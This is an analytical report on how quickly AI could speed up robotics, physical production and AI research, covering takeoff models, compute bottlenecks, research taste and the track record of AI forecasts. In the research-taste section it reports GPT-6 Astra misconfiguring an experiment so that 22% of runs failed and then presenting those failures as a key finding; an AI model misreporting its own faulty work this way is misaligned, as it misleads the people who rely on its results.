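Robots are usually compared with self-driving cars, which took more than a decade to get from early road tests to paid rides. Household or workshop robots might advance faster because their mistakes are less likely to kill someone and because they start with much better AI. The comparison is still a good reason to distrust forecasts based only on demonstrations, which can also mislead because a person may be controlling the robot. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026) describes a humanoid military robot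 shown on Chinese television on December 3, 2026. Its maker says it can patrol by itself, but part of the footage showed a humanoid copying a journalist in a motion-capture suit.

### The case for fast progress

The opposing forecast is that better general AI will make much of this slow work unnecessary. Amelia Michael, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), warns that robotics could improve faster than past trends imply. Michael suggests that general models could control robots directly or call on smaller models for fast movements. They could also build simulations realistic enough to train robots in, work out from ordinary videos how people's hands move, or invent better training methods.

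In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola writes that a general model in the cloud could control any robot with an internet connection, so existing machines could become more capable overnight without new parts. According to Robocurve's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, leading AI companies are aiming for general-purpose robots by 2028.

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that hardware is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s and have performed surgery that way, so an equally skilled AI could use the same machines. The argument is strong for tasks that people do well by remote control, but if an expert operator can't free a rusted bolt through a robot, better AI alone won't enable the robot to do it.

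Michael concedes that coding agents had not yet sped up robotics dramatically by August 2026, perhaps because robots need more real-world data. Results since then favour the fast forecast for understanding tasks and planning movements, but they provide much less evidence about grasping and almost none about whether robots can run for months without breaking down. AI control could well approach human skill on ordinary manual tasks within about five years of a superhuman coder, and sturdy, affordable robot hands could arrive somewhat later.

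### AI directing human workers

Until robots can do a manual task, a person can do it on an AI's instructions. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes this as the first of three stages in the growth of physical production. The second is fully automated robot factories, and the third is microscopic machines. In the first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch the job and advise them.

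Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People move from office work that AI has taken over |
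| **Combined** | **12, rounded to 10** | |

The factor of three looks weakest. Top firms may owe their lead to better machines, stronger brands or better workers, which an AI manager can't give every firm. If well-run firms also attract the best workers, the table double-counts part of that advantage.

The calculation also assumes that machines and materials keep up with labour. The first and last factors together amount to four times as much labour. In a standard economic model where output grows with labour to the power 0.6, four times the labour with the same machines gives only 2.3 times the output. Multiplying by the factor of three for organisation brings the total to about 7, or 3.4 if better organisation gives a factor of only 1.5. Even 3.4 would be an enormous gain, and it requires no progress in robots.

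In engineering, this would be a separate job. Suppose a technician spends four hours on a faulty prototype board, three deciding what to measure and one probing and soldering. If an AI reads each measurement and immediately names the next one, the technician can finish in just over an hour. The technician still probes and solders with steady hands, notices when a component smells burnt, and can refuse an instruction that looks dangerous.

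The effect on pay is harder to predict. By the weak-link logic, skilled manual work becomes more valuable as design improves. But if the AI supplies most of the knowledge, more people can do the job, including engineers who no longer write software. Experienced technicians will probably keep an advantage longest in work that takes practised movements, such as fine soldering, because advice alone can't teach them quickly.

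Construction could need very large numbers of such workers. Epoch AI notes that the United States already lacks hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers. More than 6,000 people were working on OpenAI's data centre site in Abilene, Texas, in autumn 2025, so ten similar projects at once would need over 60,000. Many have to be electricians, whose apprenticeships usually take four or five years. An AI could guide a less experienced worker through much of the wiring, but licensing rules may still limit what that worker is allowed to do alone.

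### Robot factories that build robots

Once robots can do all the physical work, they can also make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would then take to double.

Davidson and Hadshar start with American factories, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output went into copying the buildings and equipment, doubling them would take 5.4/2.6, or about two years. They guess that superhuman management would shorten this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

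The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover a price of $100,000 in five months. New factories take time and money to build, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI design and management might lower it to about one year.

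The sixfold advantage over a human worker is the most doubtful number here. If a robot worked three times the hours of an average person at half the speed, it would earn $60,000 a year and take 20 months to pay for itself, not counting the cost of new factories. The speed-up from AI management in the factory estimate is a guess, and the figures leave out the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

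Binder includes those by using official data on what 402 American industries buy from one another. A fully automated economy that reinvested its output would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. This makes the yearly doubling more credible once every necessary task is automated, but does not show when that will happen.

Growth would also start slowly, because the world has few capable robots. Even if AI could do all human cognitive work today, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. Binder also expects demand for manual workers to boom during that time, before robots replace them. Investors would outbid other customers for machinery and construction workers, and factories might employ more people than before.

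Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because people freed from the other 19 could move to that one. But if only a tenth of them could learn to repair the machines that make chips, and nobody else could do it, the shortage would come far sooner.

### From one capable robot to enough robots

Hyundai plans to put more than 25,000 Atlas humanoid robots into its own and Kia's factories by 2028 and to build the capacity to make 30,000 a year, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Atlas has been training on real production tasks at a Hyundai plant in Georgia since September 2026. If the world started by making 30,000 capable robots a year and doubled production annually, it would take more than eight years to make 10 million, or about five if ten companies each started at that rate.

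Engineering laboratories need far fewer robots than building sites do. A workshop with ten technicians might manage with five robots, and its owner would pay a high price for them if prototyping were delaying a valuable product. Laboratories could therefore have enough robots several years before building sites do.

Robots will advance first in structured workplaces. In November, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Engineers can make other work more predictable, for example by adding contact points to a prototype board so a machine can test it. Within two to five years of a superhuman coder's arrival, robots could take over most repeated tasks in factories and test laboratories. Technicians would still be needed for unusual prototypes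 for a few more years.

Repairing old machines, rewiring occupied buildings and working on crowded construction sites could need people for ten to twenty years, including the time to develop capable robots and build enough of them. Data centre construction should need people for less time, because builders can assemble more of each data centre in a factory, leaving simpler work on site. A good sign that this limit is ending would be a robot that repairs machines it has never seen, at sites its developers have never visited, as reliably as an experienced mechanic.

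## AI research as a case: experiments, computing power and judgement

Several of the waits estimated so far, such as ten to twenty years for robots that can repair old machines, depend on how fast AI improves. If such robots needed six more years of AI progress at today's pace, plus two years to build enough of them, tripling the speed of AI research would cut the wait from eight years to four. Waits that depend little on AI progress, such as the months a chip spends in the factory, would change much less.

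The speed of AI research therefore affects how long most other bottlenecks last. AI research is closer to pure software than most engineering, so a superhuman coder should speed it up more than it speeds up other fields. How much more depends on what AI researchers do besides writing code.

### The research loop with free coding

A researcher chooses an experiment, such as a change to the way a model learns, then codes it, runs it on AI chips and works out what the result means. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into over sixty tasks, including watching training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working, but these four steps are enough to show what would change if coding were free.

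Suppose choosing an experiment takes one day, coding it four days, running it four days and interpreting it one day. Ten researchers, each repeating this ten-day loop, together finish one experiment a day. If coding took no time, the loop would take six days and they would finish about 1.7 a day.

The company could then add a thousand AI agents to choose and interpret experiments, but computing power would be the bottleneck. If it has enough chips for ten runs at once, it can finish at most 2.5 experiments a day, however many agents it adds.

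The company can get more out of the same chips in two ways. If it stops the less promising half of the runs after one day, the average run takes 2.5 days and the limit rises to four a day. It can also choose better experiments. If one run in four leads to an improvement instead of one in ten, the company makes one improvement a day, ten times as many as at the start. This is why research taste matters so much once coding no longer limits research. *TastyBench*, a project to measure taste in language models, describes it as a multiplier on computing power.

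Each run takes time, however well the experiments are chosen. If ten improvements each need a four-day run, and each run has to be chosen using the result of the one before, the series takes at least 40 days. More chips allow more experiments at each step, but they don't reduce the number of steps unless somebody finds a way to test several at once.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to put dates on the automation of AI research, and it represents most of these limits. In simplified form, its central equation is

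growth rate of S = research taste × experiment throughput / S^β

Here S is software efficiency, or how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. Research taste is the average value of an experiment. Throughput depends on both coding labour and computing power, so extra coding labour raises it less and less as computing power runs short. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

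For example, if β = 1 and research effort (taste times throughput) suddenly rises tenfold and then stays constant, software at first improves ten times as fast. Once S has grown tenfold, progress returns to its old speed. Lasting acceleration requires research effort to keep growing, and with limited chips most of that growth has to come from taste.

The model has three stages. The first ends when AI can replace a company's whole coding staff, and the second when its research taste matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. For this stage, the AI Futures Project calculated whether better taste alone could make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the one before. With the median settings of one forecaster, Eli Lifland, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. But doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and growing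 computing power can speed up progress even in the others.

Many of the inputs are guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one hard-to-measure parameter, for whether AI masters ever longer tasks at an accelerating rate, can move the forecast date for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. A later revision of the model, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reduces this problem by relying mainly on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

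The revision also accounts for training time, which the first version left out. A company has to train a new model before it can benefit fully from a better training method. If that takes three months, AI researchers can replace themselves with better versions only four times a year, however quickly they find new ideas. Including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### AI 2027 and the objection from Amdahl's law

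The same group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had assumed much larger speedups. Its forecasters estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or extra computing power, then divided that time by the speedup they expected from AI.

| Milestone | Assumed speedup of AI research | Time people would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 3.4 years |
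| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | |

Even if the speedup stayed at the lower value throughout each step, 117 years of human research would take less than two.

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speedups require AI to accelerate almost every detail of the work. AI research also includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these will be harder to automate than others. According to a calculation in the discussion that followed, research can become at most 100 times as fast if AI gives little help with ten activities that each make up 0.1% of the work.

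One of the *AI 2027* forecasters endorsed the reply that a superhuman researcher, by definition, has no such gaps, because it must be at least about as good as people at every activity that could hold research back. If it only matches people at those ten activities but works 30 times as fast, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. Any lower limit would have to come from something other than the researchers, such as a shortage of computing power.

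Newman agreed that the objection came largely from a misunderstanding of the milestones. The remaining disagreement was mainly about the period before AI reaches the superhuman researcher milestone, when many fast agents with poor judgement might add little and people might still have to choose the experiments.

The reply works for the larger speedups, but it relies on a definition that makes the milestone harder to reach. It doesn't explain the fivefold speedup for a superhuman coder, which may have only average research taste. In the ten-day loop, cutting coding time to zero made each experiment only 1.7 times faster. A fivefold speedup would also require much better use of the chips. In the December 2025 model, AI that falls short of a superhuman coder has considerably less effect on research than in *AI 2027*, and this change alone pushed the forecast for a superhuman coder back by about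 two years.

### Could computing power prevent a large speedup?

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that a shortage of chips would soon stop AI from speeding up its own development. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs their argument using the kind of production function that Jones and Tonetti use. Here the inputs are computing power and thinking, whether by people or AI, and the output is the speed of software progress. The table shows the factor by which progress speeds up at different elasticities of substitution, σ, if both inputs have equal weight and computing power stays fixed. The last column follows from the earlier formula for infinitely productive tasks, with s = 1/2.

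| σ | 100 times as much thinking | A million times as much | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 8 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital. If AI research were similar, even an endless supply of superintelligent researchers could make it only about six times as fast.

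Forethought considers a limit that low implausible. Abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, make every program more efficient and come up with much better ideas, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. If that is right, researchers no better than today's best could already reach the supposed limit. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and people in a field may overrate how much its best researchers contribute.

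More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that efficiency doesn't let a company run more of these. Forethought answers that software progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though such experiments have become scarcer because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power.

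A weakness of this answer is that the progress happened while training runs were growing. In a later research note, Forethought concedes that some new methods work better only at larger scale. It adds that if software would improve half as fast without ever larger training runs, this could very plausibly prevent an explosion. This seems a better argument for the sceptics than the one from manufacturing.

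Forethought put the chance of an extreme speedup at 10% to 40%. It defined this as AI improving software enough within a year to make training runs on the same hardware as effective as if they had over 100,000 times the computing power. Much smaller speedups would already matter for engineering, and the two sides disagree less about them. With 100 times as much thinking, research becomes four times as fast on the manufacturing estimate and ten times as fast with no hard limit.

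Computing power won't stay fixed either. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of this presumably went to serving customers, so a company willing to lose revenue could also move chips from customers to experiments. It could do that quickly but not repeatedly, and further growth depends on building data centres.

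### Can a million researchers work at once?

In most models of automated research, a million AI researchers provide a million times as much research effort, apart from some diminishing returns. Trammell (2026) questions this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second identical factory doubles the output of robots, but a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds no new discovery. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

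Trammell gives two reasons why there is a limit to how fast AI research can go at any given moment. First, some training calculations must wait for earlier ones. A run of a million sequential steps, each taking a second, lasts almost 12 days, and extra chips help only if they shorten a step or reduce the number of steps. Second, agents have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and spread out across promising directions.

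AI agents can coordinate much more easily than people can. A new copy starts with everything the others know, and agents can share code and experiment records without years of training. But copies also share blind spots. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Training could, however, make future agents much more varied than today's.

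What matters in the long run is how fast the tools for dividing and combining research improve. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, progress can explode as the usual models predict.
- If they improve faster than AI technology in general but more slowly than research effort, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
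- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but the progress does not keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which case is realistic. Trammell proposes testing this by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same research problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, then improve the agents' coordination tools and check whether that size increases. Because NanoGPT is small, the experiment would reveal more about coordination than about delays from large training runs.

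Even the third case allows a large one-time gain when agents replace people. An engineer waiting for better robots would benefit from that gain whether or not an explosion followed.

### Would AI run out of data?

Models have improved partly because companies trained them on more and better data, much of it from people. Forethought examined whether a lack of data could stop AI from accelerating its own development and concluded that it would only slow the process.

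Today's models understand their own technology so well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When an AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material to learn from, and a few papers by the inventor won't be enough as long as models need far more examples than people do. Forethought calls the resources needed to produce the missing examples a "paradigm tax".

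Training data also gets harder to improve. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, but once a model is better than the experts, it has to create better examples itself. It can do this where checking an answer is easier than finding one, and models already learn some superhuman skills this way.

Forethought argues that these handicaps are about the same at every stage. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. This conclusion depends heavily on the handicap staying constant. If the multiplier doubled with each advance, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, each advance would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. There is little evidence either way, because no AI has yet had to learn a technology that only AI has developed.

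A shortage of training data seems more likely to cause delays before that stage. Forethought notes that there is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that shows research taste, so companies may have to record researchers at work or build practice tasks for many parts of the job.

### How good is AI's research taste?

Taste is hard to test because the outcome of a research decision may take months to appear. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees.

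The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response limit so low for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A person who trusted that result could have used months of computing power to study a question that arose from a faulty setting.

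Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that having them choose among several attempts would not fully solve the problem.

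These results need some caution because Epoch AI mostly studies trends in AI and does not train leading models. It also removed a chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough, so the other tasks remain partly because models still fail at them. But designing an experiment and noticing what went wrong are central to any kind of research.

AI looks better on narrower tests. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models compare proposals for AI safety research and score points for agreeing with experienced researchers. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the human judges had only about ten minutes per proposal. More fundamentally, the benchmark can't show that AI has surpassed people,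 because a model with better taste than the judges would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong.

### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have better access to evidence than anyone else, but most of what they publish is their employees' opinion. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated speedup of coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compares this with a METR study that found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The update suggests that Anthropic's employees, in contrast, overestimate the speedup. The factor of about 2 given earlier is one author's compromise.

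Research also speeds up less than coding does. Coding four times as fast shortens the ten-day loop to seven days, which makes research 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a speedup of 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole. AI may not improve 1.7 times as fast, though, because chips could limit how much the extra labour achieves.

AI companies still describe people as being in charge of research judgement. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, the Anthropic Institute says that Claude can match or surpass people at writing code and running experiments, but that research taste still clearly belongs to humans. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. Interns do much of the work but usually don't choose the research direction.

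### How long human judgement would help

Lifland now estimates that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. The first superhuman coder is expected to choose experiments at least as well as the median researcher. If both estimates are right, a company could at first make up to four times as much progress with the same chips by having its best researchers, rather than the AI, choose the experiments, while its average researchers would add little.

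The benefit depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose a week of a top researcher's time costs the company $50,000. Spending that week on the plan for a $10 million training run pays off if it makes the run 0.5% more valuable. But even an hour of the researcher's time would cost more than a $1,000 experiment. Agents would also have to wait for the decision, which matters much more if a run takes an hour than if it takes a month.

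AI will therefore probably take over the choice of small experiments around the time a superhuman coder arrives, or within a year of it. AI can learn this skill quickly because small experiments need little computing power and soon show results. Human judgement about the largest runs and the overall direction of research should be needed for longer, perhaps one to three years after a superhuman coder. AI's research taste has improved quickly, and in December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of fully automated coding. If limited computing power slows progress as much as the sceptics expect, human judgement could still be needed for five years or more.

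People may still need to check results after AI can handle the rest of research judgement. One of the forecasters behind the mid-2026 update suggests that "epistemics and alignment" could become the bottleneck, meaning that AI would have the technical ability but people couldn't rely on its conclusions. GPT-6 Astra's supposed finding is a small example. A good test of whether human judgement still helps would be to give a company's best researchers and a team of agents the same chips for three months, let both use AI to write the code, and compare how much each improves a model. If the agents won repeatedly and outsiders confirmed their results, human taste would no longer be adding much.

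Computing power and the length of training runs would still limit research after that, but they wouldn't create work for human researchers. People might also keep the decision about whether to train a more powerful AI, because of the risks. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume development goes as fast as technically possible, so they leave out any delay governments or companies choose to impose.

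## What dated forecasts say, and how earlier ones fared

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over AI research. Other forecasters have given dates for office work, manual work and all human jobs. Subtracting the date for software from one of these dates gives another estimate of how long a bottleneck will last, but this estimate depends heavily on exactly what the forecasters were predicting.

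### A panel forecast for all non-physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026 it asked when AI would surpass professionals at non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the exact conditions:

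- The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025.
- It must do so in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It must be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.
- More than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

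The 2050 date therefore does not account for a 20% chance that the milestone does not arrive this century. With that chance included, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s.

An AI that surpassed people in engineering, law and finance but not in psychotherapy would not meet the conditions. One that cost four times as much as the people it outperformed would still meet them, although few companies would replace anyone with it.

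The condition about agreement also matters, because predicting what a panel will say differs from predicting what will happen. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each of several scenarios as the closest to reality, then reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. Someone certain of slow progress might still expect 20% of the panel to pick a faster scenario, and the institute would have reported this as a 20% chance of faster progress. The blogger titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

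### Earlier dates for easier milestones

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, forecast a much earlier date. Experienced workers gave them over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

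"Success" here means work of minimally sufficient quality, whereas the panel's question requires AI to beat nine out of ten professionals. Mertens and colleagues also count only tasks that a language model could attempt, while the panel considers whole occupations. These differences probably explain much of the 20-year gap between the two dates. In engineering, the lower standard may be enough for routine reports but not for an aircraft's safety case.

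The best-known question about general AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus asks when one system will pass several tests of knowledge, conversation and programming, and also be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. In 2023 the median forecast was 2039, and in 2025 it was 2031, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. A robot could build the model car long before it could repair a factory machine it had never seen.

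Such forecasts also change with recent news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters and shows that all but one of those who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

Experts in one study expected most of today's workforce to remain employed in some role even if AI advances quickly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists and others to suppose that AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In that case, experts expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the economy to grow by about 4% a year.

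### Why every task and every occupation got different dates

The largest surveys of AI researchers show how much a question's wording can affect the answers. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

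An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first. In all three surveys it was much later:

| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

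Respondents to both questions were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the difference shouldn't be read as the time between inventing a technology and putting it to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) does read it that way, saying that the occupation forecast requires economic deployment as well as capability.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the difference. Before answering, the researchers who were asked about occupations had estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then thought of a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind. In a 2024 preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that some respondents may have included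 physical work only when thinking about occupations, or may have considered adoption despite instructions not to.

The forecasts even depended on the format of the answer. Researchers who named the year when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied it was 34 years away.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers on tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski advises against quoting the 50% date alone, and the answers about occupations support this advice. Many researchers gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 while many others gave probabilities near 100%, so an average describes the views of few of them.

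These answers are three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group ran another round in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" at the end of October 2025. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treated the 2023 survey as the latest of its size.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Older forecasts are a better check on how well people predict AI. The 2016 dates below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and the two from 2023 come from the later survey. The last row, included for comparison, is a prediction by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk.

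| Prediction | Made in | Predicted year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2016 | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | 2023 | 2028 | Coding agents could do this by about 2025 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | A DeepSeek model did so in 2025 |
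| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | OpenAI's agents did so in 2026 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2016 | 2027 | Driverless trucks have carried freight on a few Texas routes since 2025 |
| Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2019 | 2020 | Tesla started a small service in 2025 |

The two mathematics forecasts were wrong by about 25 years. DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, while the best student scored 90. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

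Experts had underestimated this possibility a year before. In a survey from August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025). The middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 81% (LEAP's *Wave 2*, 2025). A 60% chance by 2040 works out to about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year, and the solution came in roughly the first year.

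When asked in 2023 which jobs would be among the last for AI to take over, researchers also named computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other category. They may have seen the difficulties in their own kind of work more clearly than the difficulties in other jobs.

Driverless cars, by contrast, have spread more slowly than Musk predicted. He had a commercial reason to be optimistic, so his prediction is weak evidence of how neutral experts err. But the case does show that deployment can lag far behind a working technology. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, yet five years later it had only about 2,500 cars. The date forecast for trucks has not quite passed, but driverless trucks run on only a few routes, which is far from automating the whole occupation, and researchers in 2023 gave a later date than those in 2016.

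### Do the errors have a consistent direction?

In this small sample, digital abilities arrived earlier than forecast and use in the physical world arrived later. Part of that pattern is an artefact, because in 2026 the only error we can detect in a forecast for 2050 is that its date was too late.

A fairer comparison uses only forecasts whose dates have passed or are about to. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to write good high-school history essays in 2026, and GPT-4 could do so in 2023. AI also wrote simple Python code about three years earlier than they predicted. But they expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, and to assemble any LEGO set by late 2024. In 2026, robots could fold laundry but were generally slower than people, and they still could not assemble every LEGO set they were given.

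The pattern seems real, but the errors for digital work are much smaller here than in mathematics. Even demonstrations of the physical tasks came later than forecast, so slow adoption is not the only cause of the delays.

Short-term forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts made a year ahead were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. People could extend a recent trend by a year but had much more trouble judging how far it would go in ten or thirty years.

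### From two dates to a durability estimate

We can estimate how long a slower task would hold engineering back by subtracting the forecast date for software from the forecast date for that task. Ideally, the same people forecast both dates, because otherwise the difference may only reflect that one group is more optimistic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides such a pair. Besides the milestone for all non-physical work, it forecast when AI would complete software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours, with 80% success. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Subtracting these from the dates for all non-physical work gives

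2050 − 2030 = 20 years

for the experts, and 2047 − 2028 = 19 years for the superforecasters. With the software date held at 2030, the experts' 25% and 75% dates give a range of 9 to 35 years. The 20% chance that the slower milestone does not arrive this century comes on top of that.

The 20-year figure is rough even if both forecasts are good, because the gap between two median dates need not equal the median gap. Suppose there are three equally likely futures, in which the software milestone comes in 2028, 2030 or 2040 and the slower one in 2039, 2050 or 2065. The median dates are 2030 and 2050, however the dates are paired. If the dates pair up from earliest to latest, the gaps are 11, 20 and 25 years, with a median of 20. But if 2028 goes with 2039, 2030 with 2065 and 2040 with 2050, the gaps are 11, 35 and 10 years, with a median of 11.

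A forecaster could avoid this problem by asking directly how many years will separate the two events. The panel's medians don't show which date for one event goes with which date for the other. Early automation of software probably tends to bring early automation of other work, since better coding speeds up AI research, but the strength of that link is uncertain.

The software milestone also requires much less ability than a superhuman coder would have. If a superhuman coder arrived in 2033, three years after the eight-hour milestone, the gap would be 17 years instead of 20.

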